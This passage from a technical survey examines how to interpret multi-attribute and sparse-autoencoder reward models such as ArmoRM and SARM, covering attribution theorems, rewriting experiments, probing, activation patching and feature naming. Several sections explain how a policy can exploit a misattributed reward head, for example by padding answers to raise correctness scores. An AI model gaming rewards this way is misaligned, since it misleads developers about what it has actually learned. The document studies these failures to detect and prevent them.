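| Short and wrong (in training data) | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Short and right (new) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Long and wrong (new) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

No amount of such data can distinguish the two heads, and neither can a test set collected in the same way. Decomposing the reward doesn't help either. With a weight of 0.5 on correctness, both models attribute 0.5 of the long, right answer's reward to correctness. That figure is exact in both cases, even though one of the heads mostly measures length.

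Real features are never perfectly correlated, so suppose that content and length differ in 1% of the training answers and that the ratings follow content. On those answers head 1 is off by 0.2 and head 2 by 0.8, which gives mean squared errors of 0.0004 and 0.0064 over the whole dataset. Training would then favor head 1 over head 2, and a head that ignored length would have an even lower error. In a dataset of 35,000 ratings, the size of HelpSteer, 350 answers would distinguish content from length, which is probably enough. In a dataset of 1,000 there would be only ten. More data does not help if the annotators themselves give longer answers higher marks for correctness, because the ratings then contain the length effect and the head that predicts them best will reproduce it.

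When someone shortens a correct answer without making it wrong, the scores from the correctness and verbosity heads diverge. This kind of edit tests whether a score has been attributed to the right feature.

### Where an explanation can stop

One might object that every explanation leaves some cause unexplained. If an analyst traces a correctness score to a feature called "technical vocabulary", someone can still ask what activates that feature, and then what caused that. The design by Zhang, Shi and colleagues is open to the same question, so a complete chain of causes can't be the standard.

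However, the two heads fail even a weaker standard, under which an explanation can reasonably stop at any level of detail that lets its user predict the changes they care about. Attribute scores do not let a user predict what happens when an answer gets shorter, because the same decomposition fits two models that respond very differently to the same edit.

A coarse explanation is enough for other purposes. A developer may want to know whether the weights reward verbosity, whether safety counts for more when a prompt is dangerous, or which score to look at first after a surprising ranking. These questions are about how the model combines scores, so the developer can answer them fully from the attribute scores and weights.

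A coarse explanation is not enough to predict what a policy will learn. By padding short answers, a policy trained against head 2 can raise the correctness score of a right answer from 0.2 to 1.0 and that of a wrong answer from 0 to 0.8. Someone watching the average attribute scores during training would see correctness appear to improve. A coarse explanation is also not enough to decide whether a correctness score is safe to use on a new kind of answer, or what extra data would repair it.

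### Limits of feature attribution

Applying a standard attribution method to the correctness score may not show which parts of the input mattered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular family of methods, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail at this. These methods compare the input with a baseline, such as an average or blank input, and divide the difference in output among the input features.

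The theorems concern methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions φ add up to the whole difference from the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the input and μ the baseline distribution. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

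Two models with one feature each show the source of the problem. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A returns the input unchanged. Model B returns three times the input up to 0.5, and 2 minus the input above that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the input to 1.1 raises model A's output to 1.1 and lowers model B's to 0.9, so the attribution does not show whether the output will rise or fall.

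Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. A user looks at an attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near *x*, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its output,

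$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, which already reaches this limit. The proof uses a construction like the one above to show that, for any attribution value and any behaviour near *x*, some model has both.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every model in a rich class, such as neural networks of moderate size, but it doesn't show that a particular attribution is wrong. The proof assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same argument to work for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. To see whether the problem arises in practice, they trained ten networks, none of them a language model, on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether the output would rise or fall with a feature, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and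 Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the model's slope near the input did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

Linear models are an exception to the theorems, since all the usual methods describe them correctly. Both steps of ArmoRM's decomposition are linear for a given prompt, so the theorems don't apply to it. They do apply to the computation of the hidden state from the text, which uses the whole language model and which the decomposition omits.

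Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on one concrete question and then answering it by running the model many times. For the question of whether an output is sensitive to one feature, they describe a test that raises no false alarms and, after *n* random trials, detects real sensitivity with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here δ is how far the feature may move, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and *L* is a limit on how fast the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five trials detect sensitivity 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. With ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

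One could test a correctness score by checking whether it rises when an answer gets longer but makes the same claims. Running a reward model on thousands of answers takes little compute. Producing pairs of answers that differ only in length is harder.

### Measuring effects by rewriting answers

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, take on exactly this problem. A simple way to measure the effect of length is to compare the average reward of long and short answers in a dataset, but the long answers may also be more accurate or have fewer typos. The quantity they want instead is the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments:

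$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

*Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are versions of one answer with and without a property, identical in every other respect. Since datasets don't contain such pairs, Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only that property. But GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos, whichever property it was asked to change.

Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites rather than the original and a rewrite. One test on film reviews used an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. A review that started with a vowel and had many misspelt words got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and this version got −5.6. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel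 again, also got −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero.

The estimate is correct on average under two main assumptions. First, GPT-4o's unintended changes must have the same distribution in both directions. For example, it must not tidy up text more when lengthening it than when shortening it. Second, those changes must add to the reward independently of the property under study. This assumption would fail if a reward model gave higher scores for bullet points only in long answers.

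Reber and colleagues tested the method on FsfairX, the single-score reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As the share of misspelt words rose, the simple comparison and the single-rewrite comparison both showed an increasingly negative effect of starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. A further test used ArmoRM and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, resampled to make helpfulness and complexity increasingly correlated, until every helpful answer was complex and every unhelpful one was simple. As the correlation grew, the simple comparison's estimate of helpfulness's effect on the reward increased, while the rewrite-based estimates barely changed. Because the true effect is unknown, this test shows that the rewrite-based estimates are stable but cannot show whether they are accurate.

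The paper also lists ArmoRM's rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, before and after GPT-4o rewrote them to change their length. One short answer, written without capitals, scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147, so most of the apparent benefit of length came from other changes that remained after the shortening. Over all eight answers, the average effect of length is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how large the correction can be.

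The full comparison covered FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, which NCSOFT, a Korean games company, designed to remove biases such as a preference for length from FsfairX. The simple method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. By the rewriting estimate, FsfairX had less length bias to remove than the simple method suggested, and OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the "length bias" in reward models may come from the way people measure it. This would matter for ArmoRM's verbosity correction, which sets its penalties from correlations across a dataset rather than from controlled changes to answers.

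ArmoRM is a multi-attribute model, so these results count against the strong claim that tracing such a model's decisions to interpretable features is "not feasible". Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But Reber and colleagues treated ArmoRM as a source of a single reward. They didn't measure, for instance, how length affects its correctness score. That measurement would directly test the two-heads problem, and it could use the same rewrites.

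Even if rewriting were cheaper, the method would give only an average over many answers, not an explanation of any one score. That average can be zero because positive effects on some answers cancel negative effects on others. The method would also still cover only properties that someone thought to test and that GPT-4o can sensibly change. For example, when asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o wrote about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

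### Finding edits that reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues explain a reward model's individual decisions by rewriting the answers it ranked. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o picks out the words relevant to one quality, such as clarity, harmlessness or verbosity, then edits around those words to make the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better in that respect. Repeating this for 15 qualities gives 15 edited versions of each answer. An edit that reverses the ranking (a counterfactual) suggests that the quality mattered to the decision, while one that leaves the ranking unchanged (a semifactual) suggests that it mattered less.

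The main experiments used three single-score models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. Jiang and colleagues drew five samples of 30 comparisons from each dataset and measured how often the method found an edit to each answer in a pair that reversed the ranking. It succeeded for 69% of pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, 80% from the helpfulness data and 33% from HelpSteer2, whose answers are much longer. Random edits by GPT-4o and edits by an older tool succeeded for at most 26% of pairs.

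They then took 500 comparisons per dataset and counted how often each kind of edit reversed a ranking. On the harmlessness data, one of the 0.4-billion-parameter models was especially sensitive to edits that made a good answer harmful. It was also the only one of the three models that had trained on that data, which is some evidence that the method detects real differences.

One of their examples is close to a real case of the two heads. A user asks about the owner of a phone number, and both 0.4-billion-parameter models rank an answer that withholds private information above one that tries to find it. Making the higher-ranked answer less assertive or less appropriate in tone was enough to reverse one model's ranking, while the other's reversed only after edits that affected sensitivity to privacy or the amount of information. The models had reached the same ranking through different features,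 and only editing the answers revealed this.

Some edits exposed faults in the models. When the prompt asked about betting on dog fights, the model with harmlessness training gave a refusal a higher reward after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user, and also after GPT-4o added false information. Jiang and colleagues report similar preferences for disrespectful edits in two eight-billion-parameter models.

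Their method only needs a way to compare two answers, so it would work unmodified on a multi-attribute model's total reward. But it has no equivalent of the second rewrite. If GPT-4o also changes an answer's length or polish while making it less clear, the resulting reversal in preference is still counted as evidence about clarity. The results are therefore better for suggesting what may have caused a particular decision than for estimating how large an effect is.

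### Decoding attributes from the hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a property from a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six probes covering harmlessness and HelpSteer's five attributes. The easier version has two classes, such as correct and incorrect, and the harder version adds a class in between.

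Most of the tested models output a single score. QRM, a multi-attribute model, averaged 77.9% on the easier version, compared with 79.6% for GPM, a preference model of the same size, and 76.4% for FsfairX. No model ranked near the top on all six attributes. On the harder version, probes on several eight-billion-parameter models identified the correctness level, out of three possible levels, in only 45% to 52% of cases.

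Some of the higher figures may be less impressive than they look. Five models from different families, with two to eight billion parameters, all score exactly 90.9% for complexity on the easier version. That would happen if their probes nearly always chose the more common class.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about an attribute, but not that the reward depends on it. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two entries, one for correctness and one for verbosity, and the reward weights them 1 and 0. A probe would recover verbosity perfectly even though verbosity has no effect on the reward.

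Huo and colleagues go further with a method they call inference-time probing. For each attribute, they group the hidden states of labelled answers into clusters. If a new answer is close to an attribute's cluster centres, they interpret this as a sign that the reward relies on that attribute. But the distance doesn't involve the reward's weights, so the small example above is also a counterexample to this interpretation.

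Huo and colleagues also used the distances to filter answers while training a policy with PPO and a single-score reward model. Discarding answers that were far from every cluster produced a policy that won 62.5% of comparisons against its starting point, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% for discarding the same number of answers at random. One explanation is that distant answers are unlike the data on which the reward model is reliable, which would hold whichever attributes the reward uses.

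They also trained ten single-score reward models and found correlations above 0.8 between probe accuracy on an attribute and the resulting policies' performance on that attribute. The ten models came from only two base models and differed mainly in the amount of training data, which could easily have improved both.

### Attribution and intervention inside Skywork and ArmoRM

A Llama-style language model builds up its hidden state in stages. Each of its layers has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which transforms the information at each token, and both add their output to a running total. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that uses this structure to split a reward by its place of origin. Apart from a final normalisation step,

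$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \big(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\big) + b$$

where *w* is the vector of weights that turns the hidden state into the reward, *h*₀ is the initial representation of the last token, *a* and *m* are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers in layer ℓ, and *b* is a constant. This is a linear attribution: each sublayer gets credit for what it adds directly to the reward.

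The library can also intervene on the model through activation patching. It replaces a sublayer's output for the preferred answer with the same sublayer's output for the rejected answer, runs the rest of the model again and records how much the reward changes.

Nadaf applied the library to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which outputs a single score, and to ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench for each. By linear attribution, the last MLP sublayer was almost always among the ten most important of the 64 sublayers in both models. Patching gave a different picture. These are the rank correlations between the sizes of the two measures across the 64 sublayers:

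| Category of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Linear attribution did not predict causal importance, since the correlations between the two were not strongly positive. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLP sublayers had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching had its largest effects in the first two layers, up to 30.31 for the first MLP.

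This part of the study used one pair per category, so each column of the table is based on three pairs, whereas the full study used about 695 pairs per model. Patching all 64 sublayers took about half an hour per pair. Nadaf acknowledges that the individual correlations are only point estimates, but considers the overall conclusion robust because no strong positive correlation appeared in any of the six cases.

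Linear attribution can disagree with the results of removing a sublayer because it counts only the sublayer's direct contribution to the reward, while removal also changes what later sublayers add. If an early sublayer adds 1 to the reward directly, and a late one multiplies the early one's output by five and adds the result, the reward is 6. Linear attribution gives 1 to the early sublayer and 5 to the late one. Removing the late sublayer lowers the reward by 5, but removing the early one lowers it by 6, because the late one then has nothing to multiply. Both sets of numbers are right, but only the effects of removal can support a claim about causes.

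The same problem could affect multi-attribute models. ArmoRM's correctness score could be split among sublayers in the same way that the gating weights split the reward among attributes. The parts would add up exactly to the score, but they could still mislead about what would happen if something changed. However, the experiment ranked sublayers, not features of the text, and it didn't examine ArmoRM's attributes separately. By default, the library represents ArmoRM's reward by the plain average of its 19 attribute directions, which leaves out the gating network.

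Nadaf also measured how far through the network the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer first reaches half its final size. In Skywork this happens about 90% of the way through for every category, and in ArmoRM between 64% and 78%, with much more variation between pairs. The ten most important sublayers by attribution also overlap less between categories in ArmoRM. Nadaf interprets the earlier and more variable emergence of the gap as a sign of the multi-attribute design with its gating network. That is doubtful, because the attribute ratings never changed ArmoRM's backbone, which came from FsfairX. Repeating the measurements on FsfairX with its original single output would show how much of the difference comes from the attributes.

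The library also looks for directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts such as agreement, verbosity and hedging, then adds them to the hidden state and measures the change in reward. In Skywork, adding the agreement direction raised the reward by about 1.0 per unit. The effects in ArmoRM were about a hundredth of that size or less, but much of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards. Adding one unit of the helpfulness direction changed Skywork's reward by 0.85, or 13% of the average gap between the answers in a helpfulness pair. In ArmoRM it changed the reward by 0.0079, or 10% of that model's much smaller average gap. This suggests that interventions on named directions are possible in a multi-attribute model too, even though ArmoRM's averaged reward direction is less closely aligned with any single concept.

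### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Attribute scores with different names could still depend on the same parts of a model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for such sharing in 54 small, single-output reward models based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained one set on Anthropic's helpfulness preferences, another on its harmlessness preferences and a third on both. In each model they identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

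The sets of neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. High activation doesn't prove that a neuron matters, so Tanwar and Atanasova also switched groups of neurons off in the models trained on both kinds of preference:

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
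|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared group's larger size accounts for some of the difference. With two sets of equal size, a 50% overlap means the shared group contains twice as many neurons as either of the other groups. But its effect on harmlessness tasks was more than eight times as large.

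Tanwar and Atanasova also tested whether the shared neurons affect both objectives in the same way. They copied the neurons' activations into a mixed model, once from a helpfulness model and once from a harmlessness model, and checked whether accuracy on each task moved in the same direction both times. A score of 1 means it always did, and −1 means it never did. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to conclude much. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons seem to carry information that pushes the mixed model in opposite directions depending on which model it came from.

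The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones, whereas Bai and colleagues had found that one reward model could learn both kinds of preference. The models here are very small by current standards, and many scored below chance on the harder helpfulness tasks, so larger models may show a different amount of interference.

None of the 54 models has attribute outputs, so the evidence about multi-attribute models is indirect. It is still relevant to ArmoRM, whose helpfulness and safety scores share one backbone. If some neurons in that backbone affect both scores, an edit that makes an answer safer could lower its helpfulness score, and the decomposition would show a loss of helpfulness even if the answer is just as useful as before. Testing this would require switching off or patching neurons in ArmoRM and recording the 19 scores separately, which none of these studies did.

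## Reading the reward from sparse features instead of rated attributes

The Sparse Autoencoder-Enhanced Reward Model (SARM), a rival design by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, has no rated attributes. GPT-4o names its features only after training, by reading texts that activate them.

### How SARM computes a reward

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of features, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list. With *h* for the hidden state (which was *z* in ArmoRM's formulas), *z* for the features and *b* for a learned offset,

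$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction. Since only *k* features can describe any one text, researchers hope that each feature will represent one recurring property, such as profanity, which the objective encourages but does not guarantee.

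Zhang and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 50 million sequences of web text, about a billion tokens, using hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3 models. They took only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features that reflect the whole sentence, and features learned from every token often respond to particular words.

To build the reward model, they attached the encoder to the middle layer, discarded the decoder and all later layers, and gave each feature one weight:

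$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, w_i$$

Here *M* is the number of features in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the hidden state comes from the final token of the combined prompt and answer. Training the reward model used about 80,000 preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss. It adjusted the weights *w* and the layers below the encoder, while the encoder stayed frozen. The autoencoder took 40 hours to train on a consumer graphics card (an RTX 3090), and the reward model took 40 hours on a data-centre card (an A100).

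Suppose *k* is 2 and the encoder computes 3.0, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.1 for four features with weights 0.5, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3. TopK keeps the first and third, so the reward is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. If an edit to the answer raises the fourth value to 2.5, TopK keeps the first and fourth, and the reward becomes 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. The edit has removed the third feature's penalty by strengthening an unrelated feature, even though the encoder still computes 2.0 for the third. Both sums are exact, but this effect isn't visible in either one.

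### Whether a person can read 192 terms

The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has entries, and *k* is 3/64 of the number of entries. For the larger backbone, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, the published ratios imply 65,536 features, with 192 active per answer.

These 192 terms are far fewer than the 4,096 in a dense hidden state, but about ten times as many as ArmoRM's 19 attributes. A comparison of two answers could involve up to 384 features. In practice a reader would look at the few largest terms, which works only if those terms dominate. If all 192 contributed equally, the top ten would account for about 5% of the total. Zhang and colleagues do not report how concentrated the contributions are.

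Their experiments suggest that shorter lists are possible. On the smaller backbone, cutting *k* from 144 to 48 lowered the overall RewardBench 2 score only from 62.5 to 62.0. They did not test values below 48, so it is unclear how short the list could get before accuracy drops much.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

The largest SARM has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The next best model in the comparison, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.5. Zhang and colleagues also trained two variants of their model, one in which a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the encoder and one whose autoencoder had learned from every token:

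| Encoder | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Pretrained on all tokens | 71.5 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Pretrained on last tokens (SARM) | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |

The overall score is the average of the six domains. Almost half of the 5.2-point gap between SARM and the random version comes from the Ties domain, where questions have several acceptable answers. The random version scored slightly higher in maths.

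Zhang and colleagues conclude that SARM benefits from the structured, interpretable features that the autoencoder extracted. The experiment shows that pretraining the encoder helps, but a pretrained encoder also preserves much of the information in the hidden state, because the decoder had to rebuild that state from the encoder's output. That could raise accuracy even if the features weren't interpretable. A more informative baseline would put an ordinary linear head on the same shortened backbone and train it on the same pairs, which would show how the sparse layer affects accuracy.

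Both smaller models use a backbone with three billion parameters. The version cut at layer 14 scored 62.5 and the one cut at layer 21 scored 64.2. Cutting earlier lowered the score much further, to 53.6 at layer 10 and 36.2 at layer 7. Scores changed little with dictionary size, staying between 62.5 and 63.9 as the dictionary grew from 8 to 32 times the size of the hidden state. The results for the largest dictionary and for a cut at layer 28 differ in only one digit, so one of them may be a copying error.

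### Names that GPT-4o writes

To name the features, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on RM-Bench and collected texts that activated each one. GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation of what those texts had in common and rated their consistency from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). The paper with its appendix presents ten features in detail, including these:

| Feature | Name | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One text that activated it |
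|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | Praise for code that is easy to maintain |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 | The same sentence about code |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

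All ten weights have the expected sign, which is some evidence in SARM's favour. The training didn't specify which features were good, yet the model learned to reward features with names like "ethical considerations" and penalise those with names like "harmful actions". But these are case studies chosen for presentation, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many features received a name or how the consistency ratings were distributed.

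Some of the texts also fit their feature names badly. Feature 60427 is named for ethical considerations, but one of its texts is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If the feature partly detects such lines, its positive weight encourages a policy to add them, which a developer who trusted the name would not expect. The sentence about code appears under two features with different names. The same sentence can activate both features, but the duplicate shows how much a name depends on the other examples listed.

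The AAAI proceedings version of Zhang and colleagues' paper illustrates another ambiguity with a feature called "profanity", which responds both to a description of a foul-mouthed robot and to someone's decision to stop cussing. Both texts are about swearing, but only the first describes a character who swears. If the feature's weight is negative, helpful advice on how to stop swearing could lose reward.

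The prompt gives GPT-4o only texts that activate a feature, so GPT-4o can't detect when a name is too broad. For example, a feature that responds only to credit card theft could get the name "illegal activity" because every example involves a crime. Including texts about burglary that don't activate the feature would reveal the mistake.

The autoencoder learned its features from the original language model, but reward training then changed the layers below the encoder. A feature that originally responded to one thing could therefore come to carry information about another. For this reason, it was right to name the features after reward training, but by then the reconstruction objective, which was supposed to keep each feature to one property, no longer applied. Comparing the texts that activate each feature before and after reward training would show how much the features had changed.

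### Changing the weight of a safety feature

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could control the reward through a single feature. They looked for features that were more active in chosen than in rejected answers on RM-Bench's safety questions, took the one with the highest score, and multiplied its weight by a constant. They then scored the answers in RewardBench 2, divided into a target group of chosen answers to safety prompts and a complement of all other answers. Rewards rose clearly in the target group and hardly changed in the complement.

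If *c* is the constant, the reward of an answer changes by

$$\Delta r = (c-1)\,w_i\,z_i$$

With a weight of 0.1, an activation of 2 and *c* = 5, the reward rises by 0.8. An answer that doesn't activate the feature keeps the same reward. This follows from the reward formula and would be true of any feature, whatever its name. The experiment measured where the feature is active, which is mostly on safe answers to safety prompts.

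Zhang and colleagues chose the feature on one benchmark and tested it on another, so its selectivity isn't an accident of the first dataset. The complement includes unsafe answers to the same safety prompts, which suggests that the feature detects more than a dangerous topic. This is less certain, because the complement also contains answers from five other domains, which could have hidden a shift in the unsafe answers.

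The control is also useful in itself, because a developer can change one weight in SARM without changing the scores of answers that lack that feature. In ArmoRM every answer has a score for every attribute, so changing the weight on safety can change every answer's score.

However, a test of feature-level attribution has to change the text, and this experiment changed only a weight. It can't distinguish between two names that fit the same answers. Suppose that one analyst thinks the safety feature detects safe content and another thinks it detects refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". Both would expect the result that Zhang and colleagues found, but they disagree about other answers:

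| Answer | If the feature detects safe content | If it detects refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gives safe advice without refusing | Active | Inactive |
| Says it can't help, then gives harmful instructions | Inactive | Active |

### How to test a feature's name

One test of a feature's name is whether it lets someone predict new activations. The experimenter gives a person or a second model the name and a set of texts, half of which activate the feature, and asks which ones do. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The inactive texts should include near misses, such as a text about burglary that doesn't activate a feature named "illegal activity". Repeating the test with names shuffled between related features would show whether the specific name helps or any name from the same subject area would work as well.

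A second test is to edit the answers. If a feature detects courteous closing lines, adding such a line to an answer should activate the feature and change the reward by about *w_i z_i*. Editing can have side effects, so the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues developed would be useful here too. The experimenter would also have to record which other features entered or left the top *k*, since such a swap can change the reward, as in the earlier example.

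Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, apply a similar sequence of tests to a different kind of reward model, which has several linear heads, called experts, on a frozen backbone and a router that weights them according to the prompt. The experts learn from pairwise preferences alone. The first test checks whether the prompts sent to an expert share a subject, the second whether the expert is actually better on that subject, and the third whether reweighting the experts can produce new preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues argue that the first test alone is not enough, because an expert whose prompts share a subject may still behave just like the others.

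One experiment trained five experts on questions about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics without giving the model topic labels. With ordinary training, 60.8% of the prompts routed most strongly to each expert belonged to its main category, and the experts were no better than average in that category. Penalties that encouraged sparse routing and distinct experts raised the figure to 84.8%, and the experts beat the average in their own category by 5.6 points, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. The experts' names describe the prompts they handle, not the answer properties they reward, so the result cannot replace feature-level attribution.

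Wang and colleagues have two objections to reward models built on sparse autoencoders. First, the autoencoder learns its features separately from the reward, so the features may have little to do with preferences. Second, the feature weights are usually the same for every prompt. Both objections apply only partly to SARM. The layers below its encoder are trained on preferences, although this weakens the link to the original features. And because the hidden state covers the prompt as well as the answer, a feature can respond to a combination such as a refusal of a dangerous request. SARM can then reward refusals in that context without a gating network, but only if the dictionary contains such a feature.

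### SparseRM and SAFER

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to build a reward model intended to need little data and training. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025), from a group that overlaps with SARM's, uses them to examine an existing reward model.

| | SARM | SparseRM | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it trains | An autoencoder, then the lower layers and one weight per feature | A small network on top of a frozen language model | A conventional reward model, then an autoencoder on its hidden states |
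| Preference data | About 80,000 pairs | About 1,000 pairs per task | About 102,000 safety pairs |
| How features enter the reward | As an exact weighted sum | As directions that feed a nonlinear network | Not at all; they serve for analysis |

SparseRM starts from publicly available autoencoders. For each feature, Liu and colleagues compare how often it is active in preferred and rejected answers, and keep the 128 features most typical of each group. They then measure how far the dense hidden state points in the direction of each of these 256 features, and feed the measurements into a small neural network. The resulting reward model takes little compute to train. However, all 256 inputs are generally non-zero, and a reader can't split the score into a sum of separate contributions because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

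Liu and colleagues tried several inputs with the same nine-billion-parameter backbone. These are the percentages of test pairs that each version ranked correctly:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Sparse feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
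| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones, so most of the accuracy does not depend on finding the right features. Sparse activations, the kind of input SARM uses, were about two points less accurate than the selected directions. The whole hidden state was at least as accurate as SparseRM on all three datasets.

When Liu and colleagues used SparseRM to filter training data for a policy, the resulting policies scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three tasks, slightly better than the 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 for the version that used the whole hidden state. They attribute this to sparse directions that generalise better to new answers. But their safety tests contain about 1,000 pairs, so a gap of around one point could easily be chance.

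SAFER leaves the reward model as it is. Shi and colleagues trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on safety preferences, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on their hidden states. To find features related to safety, they gave each one a contrast score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the feature's total activations in chosen and rejected answers, and *C* keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5.

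They tested these features by using them to select training pairs, then altering or removing those pairs and training new reward models. Removing the 4% of pairs that the features marked as least useful for safety raised the RewardBench safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Removing the same number at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Altering the labels of selected pairs also changed safety scores far more than altering random pairs, with little effect on chat scores. Unlike the effect of changing a weight in SARM, this result doesn't follow from the formula for the reward. It is good evidence that the 32 features as a group track something relevant to safety, but not that each feature is named correctly.

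Shi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with people's on 500 randomly chosen features. The ratings were identical for over 80% of features and never differed by more than two points. This is useful evidence about machine labelling, but only for judging how relevant a feature is to safety, not for identifying what it detects. GPT-4o and the people read the same example texts, so misleading examples could have skewed both sets of ratings.

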